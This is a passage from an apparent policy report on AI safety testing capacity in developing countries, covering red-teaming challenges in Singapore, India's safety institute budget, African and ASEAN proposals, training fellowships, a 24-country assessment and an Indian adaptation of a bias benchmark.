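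The Vietnamese team solved its easy problems within 30 minutes by exploiting the apps' weaknesses in Vietnamese. It did not get comparable results with the same approach on apps in other languages, such as Malay. This is good evidence for training testers in each country, because an average gap measured in London or Singapore does not reliably predict how a particular chatbot behaves in Khmer.

### Can most countries run a challenge like this?

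In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that joint tests and red-teaming exercises can pass on safety evaluation practices. They call public red teaming a "scalable model that most AI-developing states or regions can employ". Three of the thirteen authors worked at Humane Intelligence and one at IMDA, so these four were assessing exercises that their own organisations had run. That gave them a reason to see the exercises as a success, though they may still be right.

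Their evidence comes from Singapore's first challenge and two American exercises, all held in late 2024. In September and October, 457 adults enrolled in an online contest open to any US resident. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel adviser to invent facts and a film guide to reveal endings. The 30 highest scorers then formed the pool of participants for an event at a security conference in October, where two teams attacked office software from four suppliers. The teams also judged whether a list of risks from the US standards agency was useful for planning attacks.

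This two-stage recruitment suits a country with few known specialists, because an open contest can find talented people whom no ministry would have thought to invite. In the Singapore challenge, linguists and sociologists from six developing countries found plenty of failures after a few workshops, so red teaming for cultural harm does not require a large pool of engineers.

All three exercises took place in rich countries with government backing, and Humane Intelligence helped run each of them. The organisers needed developers willing to supply models, a platform that recorded every conversation, people to grade the results in each language, and analysts. IMDA describes human red teaming and annotation as very resource-intensive and is looking for ways to automate them. Kennedy and colleagues do not give a budget, and without one a finance ministry in Laos can hardly judge whether it could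 afford to run an exercise. Their claim is plausible for India or Indonesia, which have large research institutes, but it remains untested for "most" states.

A country can build on existing red-teaming materials. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, published by IMDA, includes the guides that IMDA gave to red teamers and annotators. UNESCO's playbook also came out of an exercise, in which UNESCO and Humane Intelligence examined how generative AI can assist gender-based violence. UNESCO (2025) presents red teaming as an accessible method for people outside technology companies, but there is still no good public record of who has used the playbook.

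India could be the first proper test of the claim. After the 2024 challenge, IMDA reported that IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, was looking to run a similar exercise in languages beyond Hindi. If IndiaAI has done so with its own staff and annotators, that would be strong evidence that the method can spread. But India was unusually well prepared. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras, its partner institute in the Singapore challenge, has a laboratory that builds benchmarks for Indian languages and conditions (Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026)). Shaastra's account does not link that work to the challenge, so it would be wrong to credit Singapore with it.

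### What people keep after an exercise

A Kenyan grader who followed Singapore's guide in a joint test has shown good judgement in Kiswahili, but has not shown that they can write a guide, set up the software or notice a scoring error like the one in the pilot. The 2026 challenge is even narrower evidence, because the organisers had built a weakness into each app for participants to find, whereas people testing a real product don't know in advance whether it has a fault or when to stop looking.

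Repeated participation is better evidence. Kenya's move from grading answers to writing tasks within a few months suggests that its team learned from the first exercise, especially if the same four people did both. Five of the six developing-country institutes in Singapore's 2024 challenge (those of India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam) returned in 2026. They nominated the red teamers both times, so they probably have staff who know what the work involves. But IMDA gave everyone the same basic training in 2026, and the two challenges tested different skills, so the institutes' return does not show how much anyone remembered.

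IMDA is the clearest case of learning in either series. It relied on Humane Intelligence for the first challenge, then ran a larger and more technical one with a different partner 14 months later. The University of Tokyo (2024), which sent people to the first challenge, held an event on how to sustain communities of this kind. Singapore and Japan can pay for that themselves, but the University of Computer Studies in Yangon may need another invitation to take part again.

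Skills are also more likely to last when testers work on a product that somebody intends to use. GovInsider describes how the technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, entered a staff-benefits chatbot in a Singaporean testing scheme. Testers questioned it in Thai, romanised Thai, English and a mixture of Thai and English. The bank's team had expected a routine check, but when asked in Thai about the stock exchange, the chatbot named particular securities in a way that users could take as investment advice. Unlike the red teamers in the challenges, the bank owned the system being tested and could change or withdraw it.

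With little extra effort, IMDA could measure how much skill participants retain. It already records individual scores, so at the next challenge it could test returning participants and newcomers on new problems before any training and compare the results. Returning participants might be keener or more able than newcomers, so it would also help to compare their results with their own 2026 scores.

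## Safety institutes, fellowships and research networks in developing countries

People who have graded answers in a joint test or attacked an app in a contest will soon forget how to do it unless an employer asks them to test again. In developing countries, that employer could be a national safety institute, a regional body, a university or a charity. Some of these bodies already test AI or train people to do it, while others are mainly proposals.

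### India's safety institute

India announced a national AI safety institute in January 2025. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, would set it up on a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research institutes and companies would join a central hub and take on projects (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025).

Official accounts disagree on whether the hub exists. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the technology ministry released that November, state that the mission "has instituted" the institute to do research, draft standards and test systems for safety. In March 2026, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described the institute as already at work. But in October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said that 13 safety projects were in place and that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution" (Business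 Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026)). A week earlier, the Hindustan Times had published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

The most likely explanation is that researchers at the spokes have grants and are doing the work, but the hub is unfinished. India may not yet have a central team that can test a ministry's chatbot.

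The budget points the same way. Figures that the government gave to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament, divide the mission's five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million rupees) as follows:

| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
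| Skills training | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Data sets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The safety allocation is roughly $2.4 million over five years, a fifth of the amount set aside for overheads. If the 13 projects shared the money equally, each would get about $180,000. That is enough for a small university team, but only two of the eight project themes, governance testing and tools for auditing algorithms, are plainly about testing. The others include privacy tools, synthetic data and methods for removing learned information from a model. Other parts of the mission may also pay for some testing.

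The India AI Mission has spent money more slowly than planned. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the mission spent ₹19 crore in 2024–25 and that the government then cut the mission's 2025–26 estimate from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore. With ₹1,000 crore budgeted for 2026–27, the mission will have used at most 18% of its money after three of its five years.

Indian researchers have done more than Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, suggested when he complained in October that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Tattle Civic Tech had already written its Hindi prompts, although for an international benchmark. In August 2026 AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and Josh Talks AI launched an evaluation platform meant to help people decide whether to deploy a system. It covers safety, cultural appropriateness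 and Indian legal reasoning, as well as speech and document processing (Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026)). Model evaluation has therefore reached at least "practised" in India, and universities and civil society groups have so far produced more of it than the national institute.

A law could change that quickly. In November Akila News (2026), a Gujarati outlet, reported that the government was considering compulsory safety tests before the release of advanced models, with about 60 days for public comment. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had promised a consultation paper within a month of 8 October, but it is late. By 6 December his ministry was citing developments in advanced AI models to explain the delay (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

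If India requires AI systems to be tested, it will need people to run the tests. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured called for a regulator that can demand tests and delay a release, and said tests should reflect India's languages, accents, castes and religions. AiEnsured would gain from mandatory testing. But Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs another technology company and opposes binding rules for the models themselves, also put the ability to test independently first.

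### Regional institutes in Africa and South-East Asia

Africa has no regional safety institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposed one, along with test sets in at least 25 African languages and an annual safety forum under the African Union. The paper found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Stephanie Kasaon, who co-wrote the paper, was probably one of the "Kenya AISI" testers in the joint tests, which makes it more likely that no institute backed that team.

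The Africa AI Council could host a regional AI safety body. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated the council, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025. A month later, in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) noted that the council had no public agenda and would probably avoid positions heavy on regulation. They proposed that it immediately convene a working group of African experts, then create a permanent task force to check that models in use meet safety standards. They argued that a regional body would be faster, because they expected countries acting alone to need a year or two just to build national AI governance.

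Pooling also makes sense for languages, since one good set of Swahili health prompts would serve Swahili speakers in several countries. But a regional task force could not stop a ministry from launching an unsafe chatbot unless that government agreed in advance to act on its test results. Without such an agreement, the task force might run good tests and still fall short of the "held" level.

South-East Asia has decided to create a regional AI safety network, a political decision that Africa has not taken. Malaysia, which chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2025, led the network's creation. A network is a smaller commitment than an institute because the testers stay on their own governments' payrolls, and several members have few testers to contribute. The network could recruit people from nine ASEAN countries besides Singapore who took part in the three-hour red-teaming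 challenge in 2026, and give them regular work attacking real public systems.

### The Global South network

Research organisations launched their own network at the Delhi AI summit on 20 February 2026. Its founders call it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, though it appeared in the session's title as the Global South AI Safety Research Network. The founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, a responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who heads Digital Futures Lab, argued that many developing countries are unlikely to get a safety institute soon and that civil society groups, which are close to the people using AI, can do part of an institute's work (Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026)).

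Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, as the basis for an incident database
- work on government procurement
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- an evaluation of whether AI health tools help clinicians.

The first and last are the closest to model evaluation, and the health project suits the network's strengths. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained at the launch that the local expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that takes the words literally could miss an emergency. A Malawian midwife would be more likely than a tester in London to think of that prompt.

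The procurement project could matter most in the long run. Aneja wants the network's test results to influence what governments buy, which would give officials a reason to commission the next test. Contract terms could also create a penalty for unsafe AI, whereas now "there is no penalty of not being safe," according to Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant.

All five were still plans in February, so the network is rated only "mentioned" on the basis of its launch. The founders include experienced researchers, some of whom were already doing similar work. But neither Aneja's list of projects nor the speeches of support included a budget. Microsoft offered investment in infrastructure and shared data, which would be useful but could create a conflict of interest if the network later wants to test Microsoft's products. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras was concerned that several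 AI safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa, China and the UN, and would need to coordinate.

The Delhi summit also produced a cheaper form of help, a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons" of shared tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt. Governments recognised it in the summit's closing text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. Shared tools save a new team months of work, but only where there is already a team to use them.

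### Training in Cape Town, Nairobi and Jakarta

South Africa has the clearest record of training in evaluation. Much of this training takes place in Cape Town, and most of the organisations involved are small.

The University of Cape Town offers a series of red-teaming workshops with "hands-on safety evaluation and testing methodologies", a curriculum in AI diplomacy for African policymakers and a 12-month fellowship with international mentors. Hands-on work would rate red teaming as "practised", but a one-line description is much weaker evidence than Singapore's account of who attacked which app. The university's researchers are also developing red-teaming frameworks for AI systems trained in Africa and sharing graphics processors with other researchers (University of Cape Town), so trainees may have a method and the equipment to use it. The university lists as outcomes the training of more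 than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, at least six publications and influence on policy in at least two countries. Round minimums like these are often a project's targets, and the list does not show how many of the researchers attended a red-teaming workshop.

A separate fellowship in Cape Town concentrated on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* credits one fellow, Omer Abead, with a framework for testing whether an AI agent knows when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents. Designing a benchmark like this is harder than running an existing one. Another fellow studied the theory of cooperation, so the programme trained researchers, only some of whom became evaluators. Leo Hyams, who directs AI Safety South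 Africa, said the fellowship had proved that Cape Town could run "world-class programmes". He is not a neutral judge, but others can examine Abead's framework.

Condor Camp, a training camp for newcomers to AI safety, has published the most useful figures on what South African trainees did afterwards. Its report to donors on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, gives most results as percentages, apparently of a group of 25. Four participants founded the first AI safety group at the University of the Witwatersrand, and two founded the first at Stellenbosch University. About 8%, which would be two people, later worked on evaluations for the UK's AI Security Institute through a group in Cape Town.

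Those two people are the best example in this region of trainees who kept using an evaluation skill. They could do the work from South Africa, but the body that received the results and could act on them was British. No South African ministry or company made a decision based on the tests, so their case rates as "practised" on the depth-of-transfer scale.

The ILINA Program in Kenya trains Africans to work on the most serious risks from advanced AI. It runs a three-week online fellowship for beginners and a longer one for junior researchers. In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the programme says it has a "creditable record" of helping people join leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but it gives no numbers. Fellows learn about AI risk and write research, which may include work on evaluation, but the three-week course would leave little time for designing tests.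 ILINA's graduates seem better prepared to advise a government on why it needs a testing body than to work in one.

AI Safety Asia's short courses prepare Indonesian civil servants to write rules, which is even further from teaching them to test AI systems. The courses can still create work for testers if an official who attends later makes testing a requirement in a contract.

### Who pays

Governments supply the larger sums, and charities and private donors supply most of the money that can be traced to training in AI safety.

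| Programme | Known amount | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Development | £80 million | Governments of the UK, Canada and others; Gates Foundation |
| India's safe and trusted AI projects | ₹20.46 crore (about $2.4 million) | Indian government |
| Cape Town cooperative AI fellowship | $20,500 per fellow | Charities and private donors |
| ILINA junior fellowship | $12,000 per fellow, requested | Private donors |

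AI for Development is a programme led by the UK's Foreign Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre. The British government put in £38 million of the £80 million total when it announced the programme in November 2023. The aims included at least eight responsible AI laboratories at African universities and help for at least ten countries in writing rules for AI. Most of this work is research and regulation. A responsible AI laboratory may well test models, but it could equally spend its grant on farming data sets or ethics studies.

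The programme's money is most likely to reach red teaming through the University of Cape Town's safety hub. Matthew Smith, who works at the Canadian centre, co-wrote the paper by Segun and colleagues that proposes an African institute. British and Canadian aid is therefore a plausible source of funds for that institute, though neither government has promised any.

Nobody separates testing from the rest of these budgets, so the percentage spent on each can't be calculated. A full group of 15 cooperative AI fellows would cost about $307,500, or roughly 0.3% of the AI for Development programme's budget. A donor government could pay for a group every year with little effect on its other work.

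Charities were willing to fund this field early, and small grants let people start within weeks. The drawback is that donors choose the subject. Many of those who support AI safety care most about catastrophic risks from advanced models, and ILINA presents its fellows in its appeal as future workers on those risks. A Kenyan hospital more urgently needs someone who can test a Swahili chatbot. The same person could learn to do both, but only if a funder pays for that kind of testing.

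### Why trained people might stop testing

No programme has published enough about its graduates to establish that many of them stop doing safety evaluations. Two common explanations, that trained people emigrate and that their grants run out, both assume that many people stop.

The evidence on emigration concerns AI researchers in general. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and attributes this to better pay and equipment at companies in rich countries. The estimate covers elite researchers from all countries, so it is a poor guide to whether a linguist from Phnom Penh will emigrate after a red-teaming contest. It is more relevant to someone like Abead, whose skills a laboratory in London or San Francisco would want.

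The way programmes define success makes emigration harder to see. ILINA counts it as an achievement when alumni join leading AI governance organisations, many of which are in Britain and the United States. That may be reasonable, since a Kenyan researcher in London can improve how a big institute tests African languages, but the move leaves Kenya with one fewer tester. Other researchers may stay only because they can't leave. The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship mention some who face restrictive visa requirements, and if these researchers can't move abroad, a local programme is their main way into the field.

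The evidence on short and uncertain grants is more direct. In Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers had money for six fellows and were asking donors for up to nine more, although they considered 12 to 15 ideal. Stipends took 46% of the cost, or about $9,400 per fellow, and research managers' salaries only 9%. Managers would remember how to run a test after the fellows had left, so this budget favours training over a lasting team. This evidence shows that the organisers could not plan far ahead, but not that any particular fellow gave up testing when a stipend ended.

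Condor Camp's surveys suggest a third explanation, a shortage of jobs. Before the camp, 15 of the 25 participants saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to working in AI safety, and afterwards only 8 did. The number worried about an uncertain career path fell only from 11 to 8, a change that could easily be chance in a group this small. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if training is good at supplying knowledge but can do little about a shortage of jobs.

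India's institute has not yet been formally constituted, and Africa's is still a proposal. Few people are available to staff an African institute, and the same ones appear across several projects. Cecil Abungu, ILINA's founder, and Joanna Wiaterek co-wrote both African proposals. Kasaon co-wrote one and is thanked in the other. The Global Center on AI Governance employs one proposal's lead author, co-founded the Global South network and is a partner of the Cape Town fellowship. If three or four of these people moved abroad or changed careers, African work on AI safety would suffer badly, even though every organisation would still exist on paper.

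The explanations lead to different remedies, so it matters which is right. If emigration is the main problem, former trainees will still be testing AI, but for foreign employers, and better salaries at home might keep some of them. If short grants are the main problem, trainees will stop testing AI within a few months of their last stipend, and a three-year grant would help more than another short course. If the main problem is a shortage of jobs, trainees will stay in the country and want to test AI but work on something else, and a government contract would help them more than any grant.

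A programme could contact its graduates one and two years after they finish to ask where they live, who employs them, when they last tested an AI system and what happened as a result. One person could phone all the graduates of a camp (about 25) or a university programme (about 20) in a few days.

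## What country assessments and interviews show

If safety evaluation training had worked in a country, someone there would be testing AI systems and publishing at least some of the results. Qiao and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in public documents on 24 countries. Dias interviewed 20 people who assess AI systems in developing regions. Together, the two studies give a broad view of how much testing capacity developing countries have and what limits it, though neither set out to measure the effect of training.

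### Rating 24 countries on public evidence

The World Internet Conference (2026) plans an annual series on the safety and governance of frontier AI, and the first edition came out in November. Qiao Qian of Renmin University of China, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led it, and the writing group came from four Beijing organisations. Other contributors included Smart Africa, Sri Lanka's computer emergency response team, the British Standards Institution and Chinese developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax. Two lecturers from the Hong Kong course on AI and cybersecurity, Wang Wei and John Higgins, also contributed. Many of those involved had an interest in how China would look, but the rating rules are public and specific, so readers can check any rating against them.

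Qiao and colleagues rated each country on 22 indicators, which they broke down into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Researchers answered the questions from public sources. They assessed laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and actions such as enforcement from records since January 2024. Predefined combinations of answers determined the country's tier on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. A country in tier S or A on an indicator has what the team calls "relatively stable arrangements". The team did not combine the tiers into an overall score or ranking.

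The indicator for red teaming and safety auditing has four questions, which combine as follows.

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Published red-team results for a specific model or system, published test results for a whole system or agent, and arrangements for safety assessment before deployment |
| A | Both kinds of published results; or whole-system results, assessment arrangements and official guidance on methods |
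| B | Published red-team results alone; or assessment arrangements plus either whole-system results or official guidance |
| C | Any one of whole-system results, assessment arrangements or official guidance |
| D | None of these |

The results can come from any institution in the country, including a company, so a single university laboratory that published one red-team result would raise its whole country to tier B. Another country could reach tier A without publishing any red-team results. A good rating means that somebody in the country has done relevant work, but a ministry there may still struggle to find a tester.

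Qiao and colleagues give most results as approximate shares, which translate into small numbers of countries.

| Indicator | Share in tier S or A | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | About 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and standards work | More than half | At least 13 |
| Safety research and risk assessment | Nearly half | About 11 |
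| Independent verification | More than 40% | At least 10 |
| Red teaming and safety auditing | Under 40% | At most 9 |
| Cross-border information sharing and exercises | Under 30% | At most 7 |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | About 6 |
| Controls on deployment | About a fifth | About 5 |

Countries did best at writing standards and attending meetings, and worst at reporting failures and restricting systems. Courses for officials have a similar balance. The shares probably overstate how well developing countries did, because 13 of the 24 countries are high-income and that group did better overall.

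The "exercises" in the table are emergency drills with AI scenarios, not joint tests like those Kenya took part in. The assessment credits joint tests generously under other headings. A country that takes part in one gets a "yes" for safety research, evaluation benchmarks and international participation. Kenya is not among the 24 countries assessed, so the ratings leave out the developing country with the best-documented experience of joint tests.

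For incident reporting, tier A requires an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record that the authorities have received or dealt with a specific incident. This demanding standard helps to explain the low share. But a country can reach even tier S without asking anyone to report near misses, because an official response to a publicly recorded incident counts instead.

A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. They cannot distinguish a ministry that tests every chatbot but publishes nothing from one that tests none. Tier D is therefore not the same as "absent" on the depth-of-transfer scale.

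### Credit for helping other countries

Indicator 6.3 covers capacity-building programmes for other countries, training at home, published guidance, free tools and whether any of these stay up to date. A country can reach tier B without a programme for other countries, but needs one to reach tier A or S. Qiao and colleagues list this indicator among neither the strongest nor the weakest for the 24 countries, which therefore appear to have done moderately well on it overall.

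A foreign programme qualifies if it includes "governance, safety or ethics". The study tour in Hangzhou, which included lessons on regulation, and Singapore's 2026 red-teaming challenge would each earn a single "yes", although only Singapore's challenge is known to have given people practice in testing. A donor can therefore reach the top tier without having taught model evaluation, red teaming or incident reporting abroad.

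The rules can also undervalue a donor that does teach testing. If a country trained foreign engineers in red teaming but offered no training at home and published no guidance or tools, it would be in tier D, because foreign programmes do not count towards tier B or C.

Qiao and colleagues recommend a better measure in their chapter on international cooperation: whether people use, maintain and update the tools they receive. The World Internet Conference could easily apply this to indicator 6.3 in the next edition of its annual series. It could record whether a programme taught each of the three safety practices, whether participants tested a system, and whether anyone in the recipient country has published a test since.

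### How much the income comparison can bear

Qiao and colleagues divided the countries by income into 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Vietnam), and a combined lower-middle- and low-income group (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The high-income group was well ahead of the other two, which were at a similar overall level. The poorest group's weaknesses were more marked in technical safety and evaluation, which includes red teaming.

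This area has four indicators, so the poorest group's result rests on

3 countries × 4 indicators = 12 ratings

and each rating is worth 1/12, or about 8.3 percentage points. Suppose an Indian laboratory published test results for an AI agent in September 2026, just after the cut-off, and this moved India from tier B to tier A for red teaming. The group's share in the top two tiers would rise by eight points, although nothing had changed in Egypt or Ethiopia. Among the high-income countries, which have 52 ratings in the same area, one such change would add less than two points. In areas with only three indicators, the poorest group has nine ratings, worth 11 points each.

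The assessment needs more countries, especially small and poor ones. Adding indicators instead would not solve this problem, because one country's ratings tend to rise and fall together. A government with an active AI regulator, for example, will probably do well on several of them. Qiao and colleagues chose countries partly by how much public information was available, which is practical but favours places that publish a lot. They do not extend their findings to countries outside the sample, and India's results would be a poor guide to Malawi or Laos anyway.

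### What practitioners told the Partnership on AI

Dias interviewed 20 people who worked in East and South-East Asia, Latin America and Africa, including people from civil society, universities and firms that sell AI assurance. Dias also drew on desk research and advice from a working group that included people from Microsoft, Mastercard and the UK's AI Security Institute. The policy brief, published in February 2026, attributes some points to "many" or "most" interviewees, some to a single interviewee, and others to published work. It is best read as informed testimony about what makes testing difficult, since 20 interviews cannot show how common each difficulty is.

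Five obstacles bear directly on training.

| Obstacle | What Dias found | Could a course remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Designing or adapting a test and running it can take several months | Partly, by teaching people to reuse existing tools |
| Computing | Renting graphics processors from Google Cloud costs from about $500 to $64,000 a month | No |
| Paid model access | Access to closed models can cost thousands of dollars | No |
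| Skills | Testers need programming and statistics, and often law, social science or knowledge of the field | Yes, though a short course can cover only some of this |
| Weak demand | Few developing countries require assurance, and few local developers pay for it | Only by training officials and buyers to ask for tests |

A programme could teach testing very well and leave four of the five obstacles largely in place, so its graduates might still do no testing when they return home.

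Many interviewees considered the shortage of computing a major obstacle. Dias cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's capacity in clusters of graphics processors, and that only 33 countries have data centres able to train or run AI. The shortage is a serious problem for anyone running a large benchmark on open-weight models, but it matters much less for a small test like the clinic's in the worked example. Interviewees who do large-scale evaluation may well see it as a bigger problem than a hospital or ministry would.

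Weak local demand for testing is harder to avoid. One interviewee told Dias that the companies carrying out AI assurance in developing countries are mainly those with international clients, because of rich-country rules such as the European Union's AI Act. If that is typical, local testers spend much of their time on products for foreign customers, while nobody commissions tests of local public services, such as a clinic's chatbot. A country could then have skilled testers without its own public services becoming any safer.

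Assurance firms gain from laws that require assurance, so their account of weak demand is partly a sales argument. Dias does not mention hospitals or ministries among the interviewees, although they could explain why they buy so few tests. Some may not know they can ask for a test, some may have no money, and some may trust the supplier. Training officials would help with the first problem and perhaps the third.

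Public funding is low. Dias puts Brazil's initial allocation for AI trust and safety at about $7 million, more than India's but far below the $65 million for the UK's institute and $36.5 million for Canada's in 2025.

Privacy law can also make safety testing harder. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, tests AI safety with federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stays on local devices, and with blockchain cryptography. Both are difficult and expensive. Dias believes that removing names and other identifying details could protect people equally well for far less money, but that Kenya's data protection law and other countries' rules on where data must stay leave AICE Africa no alternative. A clinic that tested its chatbot on real patients' messages could face the same problem, but could avoid most of it by having nurses write realistic questions about invented patients.

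For countries with few resources, Dias suggests starting with critical uses such as health care and with checks on organisations, which are easier than technical tests. Such a check might confirm that a clinic has a risk policy and a named person in charge. This is a sensible first step, but the clinic could pass without discovering that, for example, 10% of its AI system's answers in Swahili are unsafe. It would be a poor result if an assurance programme stopped at organisational checks because technical tests were harder.

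### Adapting a bias test to seven Indian languages

Dias uses the Indian adaptation of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) to show how much time a local test can take. BBQ comes from the United States and covers race, religion and disability, among other subjects, but not caste. Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025) describe in *BharatBBQ* how they adapted it at IIT Bombay.

Each question consists of a short scene and three possible answers. In one scene, a driver takes home a grandfather and grandson who were walking slowly, and the model has to say which of them was struggling to walk. The scene doesn't include this information, so the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that chooses the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. A longer version of each scene includes the answer, to test whether the model answers correctly when the facts contradict the stereotype.

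The researchers worked in six steps.

1. They asked people across India which stereotypes they had come across, and received 241 responses. They kept those that at least three people mentioned, added others from earlier research and checked each one against news or academic articles. This produced 307 stereotypes.
2. They checked 200 question templates in the BBQ categories they kept. They removed 16, changed 20 (replacing an American shop with an Indian one, for example) and reused 164 as they were.
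3. They wrote 139 new templates, including 25 on caste and 41 on regional stereotypes. Two reviewers had to approve each new template.
4. They filled in the templates to produce 49,108 examples in English, and used translation software to put them into Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Telugu, Tamil, Assamese and Odia.
5. They translated the examples back into English by software and measured how far the meaning had changed. An annotator for each language corrected those that fell below a set level of similarity.
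6. They devised a new way to score the answers.

The sixth step matters because the existing score could miss a completely prejudiced model. Half the questions ask who fits the stereotype and half ask who does not. For scenes where the correct answer is "unknown", let *S* be the number of times the model chooses the stereotyped group, *N* the number of times it chooses the other group, and *n* the number of questions. The existing bias score is

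(*S* − *N*)/*n*

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions and follows the stereotype every time. It chooses the stereotyped group for the 50 questions about who fits and the other group for the 50 about who does not. Then *S* and *N* are both 50, and the score is zero, which looks like perfect fairness. The new score counts every answer that agrees with the stereotype, whichever way the question is put:

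(50 + 50)/100 = 1

A model that chose at random among the three answers would get a new score of about a third, so even this figure needs careful interpretation. People who have only learned to run someone else's software would probably not notice either problem.

The Indian test found some bias that the American test, BBQ, missed. In scenes without a clear answer, a model from the Indian company Sarvam had a bias score close to zero on BBQ but showed bias on the Indian test. Tomar and colleagues suggest that it may have encountered the BBQ questions during training. On questions about disability, Meta's Llama model had a bias score of 0.11 on BBQ and 0.33 on the English part of the Indian test. The models were generally more biased in Indian languages than in English, though some also relied heavily on stereotypes in English when the scene left the answer open.

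Other countries could adapt the test without repeating all the work. The researchers reused 82% of the American templates they checked, so a team elsewhere could begin with those and spend its time on the prejudices that foreign tests leave out. It could also start with one language. The full Indian test has 392,864 examples in eight languages. Putting all of them to five models under four sets of instructions, as the study's design implies, would require nearly eight million answers, a scale at which a shortage of graphics processors becomes a problem.

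Tomar and colleagues work at one of India's leading engineering universities, and their project shows what a strong department can do with good language support. A course could teach the method to researchers at a weaker university in a few weeks, but they would still need paid annotators who speak Odia or Assamese.

### Other country indices

The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) presents a global index of AI governance in which China came second and was the only major developing country among the top-ranked economies. The centre takes part in China's capacity-building work, so it is not a neutral source. An overall governance ranking is also a poor measure of testing capacity, because a country with many laws and few testers could still rank highly.

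Segun and colleagues found concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in about a quarter of the African states measured. This figure is more relevant because it covers many more poor countries than the World Internet Conference's sample. However, it is less useful for telling the three safety practices apart, since a country could qualify through work on accuracy without any red teaming or incident reporting.

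### Why neither study measures the effect of training

Qiao and colleagues attribute uneven progress in safety research and red teaming to the need for specialist teams, tools and sustained investment. Dias's interviewees describe shortages of the same resources in their own work. This agreement is somewhat more convincing because the two methods have different weaknesses. A search of public documents misses unpublished tests that practitioners know about. Practitioners may exaggerate the need for their own services, which is less likely to bias a document search. Both studies also recommend cheap public tools that people can adapt to local needs.

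Qiao and colleagues find that more than half of the 24 countries they assessed do well on international participation, whereas Dias cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The results differ mostly because Qiao and colleagues give credit for UN meetings and their sample includes most of the world's largest economies. The UN figure is the better guide to participation by a small African state.

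Neither study can show whether a training programme was responsible for any country's evaluation skills. The 24-country assessment records what exists at one time and does not cover how people learned their skills. If India does well on red teaming, the reason may be its universities, engineers who returned from abroad or a course. Causation may also run the other way, because organisers of joint tests tend to invite countries that already have capable institutes.

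The interviews have a different gap. Dias spoke to people who already do assurance work, so the interviews could not show how many others took a course and never tested anything. The brief includes one programme meant to build skills. In 2024, the German aid programme FAIR Forward, the company Eticas and experts from sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region launched a method for assessing the risks and ethics of AI projects, and piloted it in six countries. Dias recommends it as a template for building assurance skills, but does not report how many participants later assessed another system on their own.

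Later editions of the country assessment could help a little. One published red-team result is enough to move a country up to tier B, so a newly trained team in Ethiopia would raise the country's rating by publishing its first test. Someone would still have to ask the team where it learned to run such tests, and the assessment would still miss unpublished work in a ministry.

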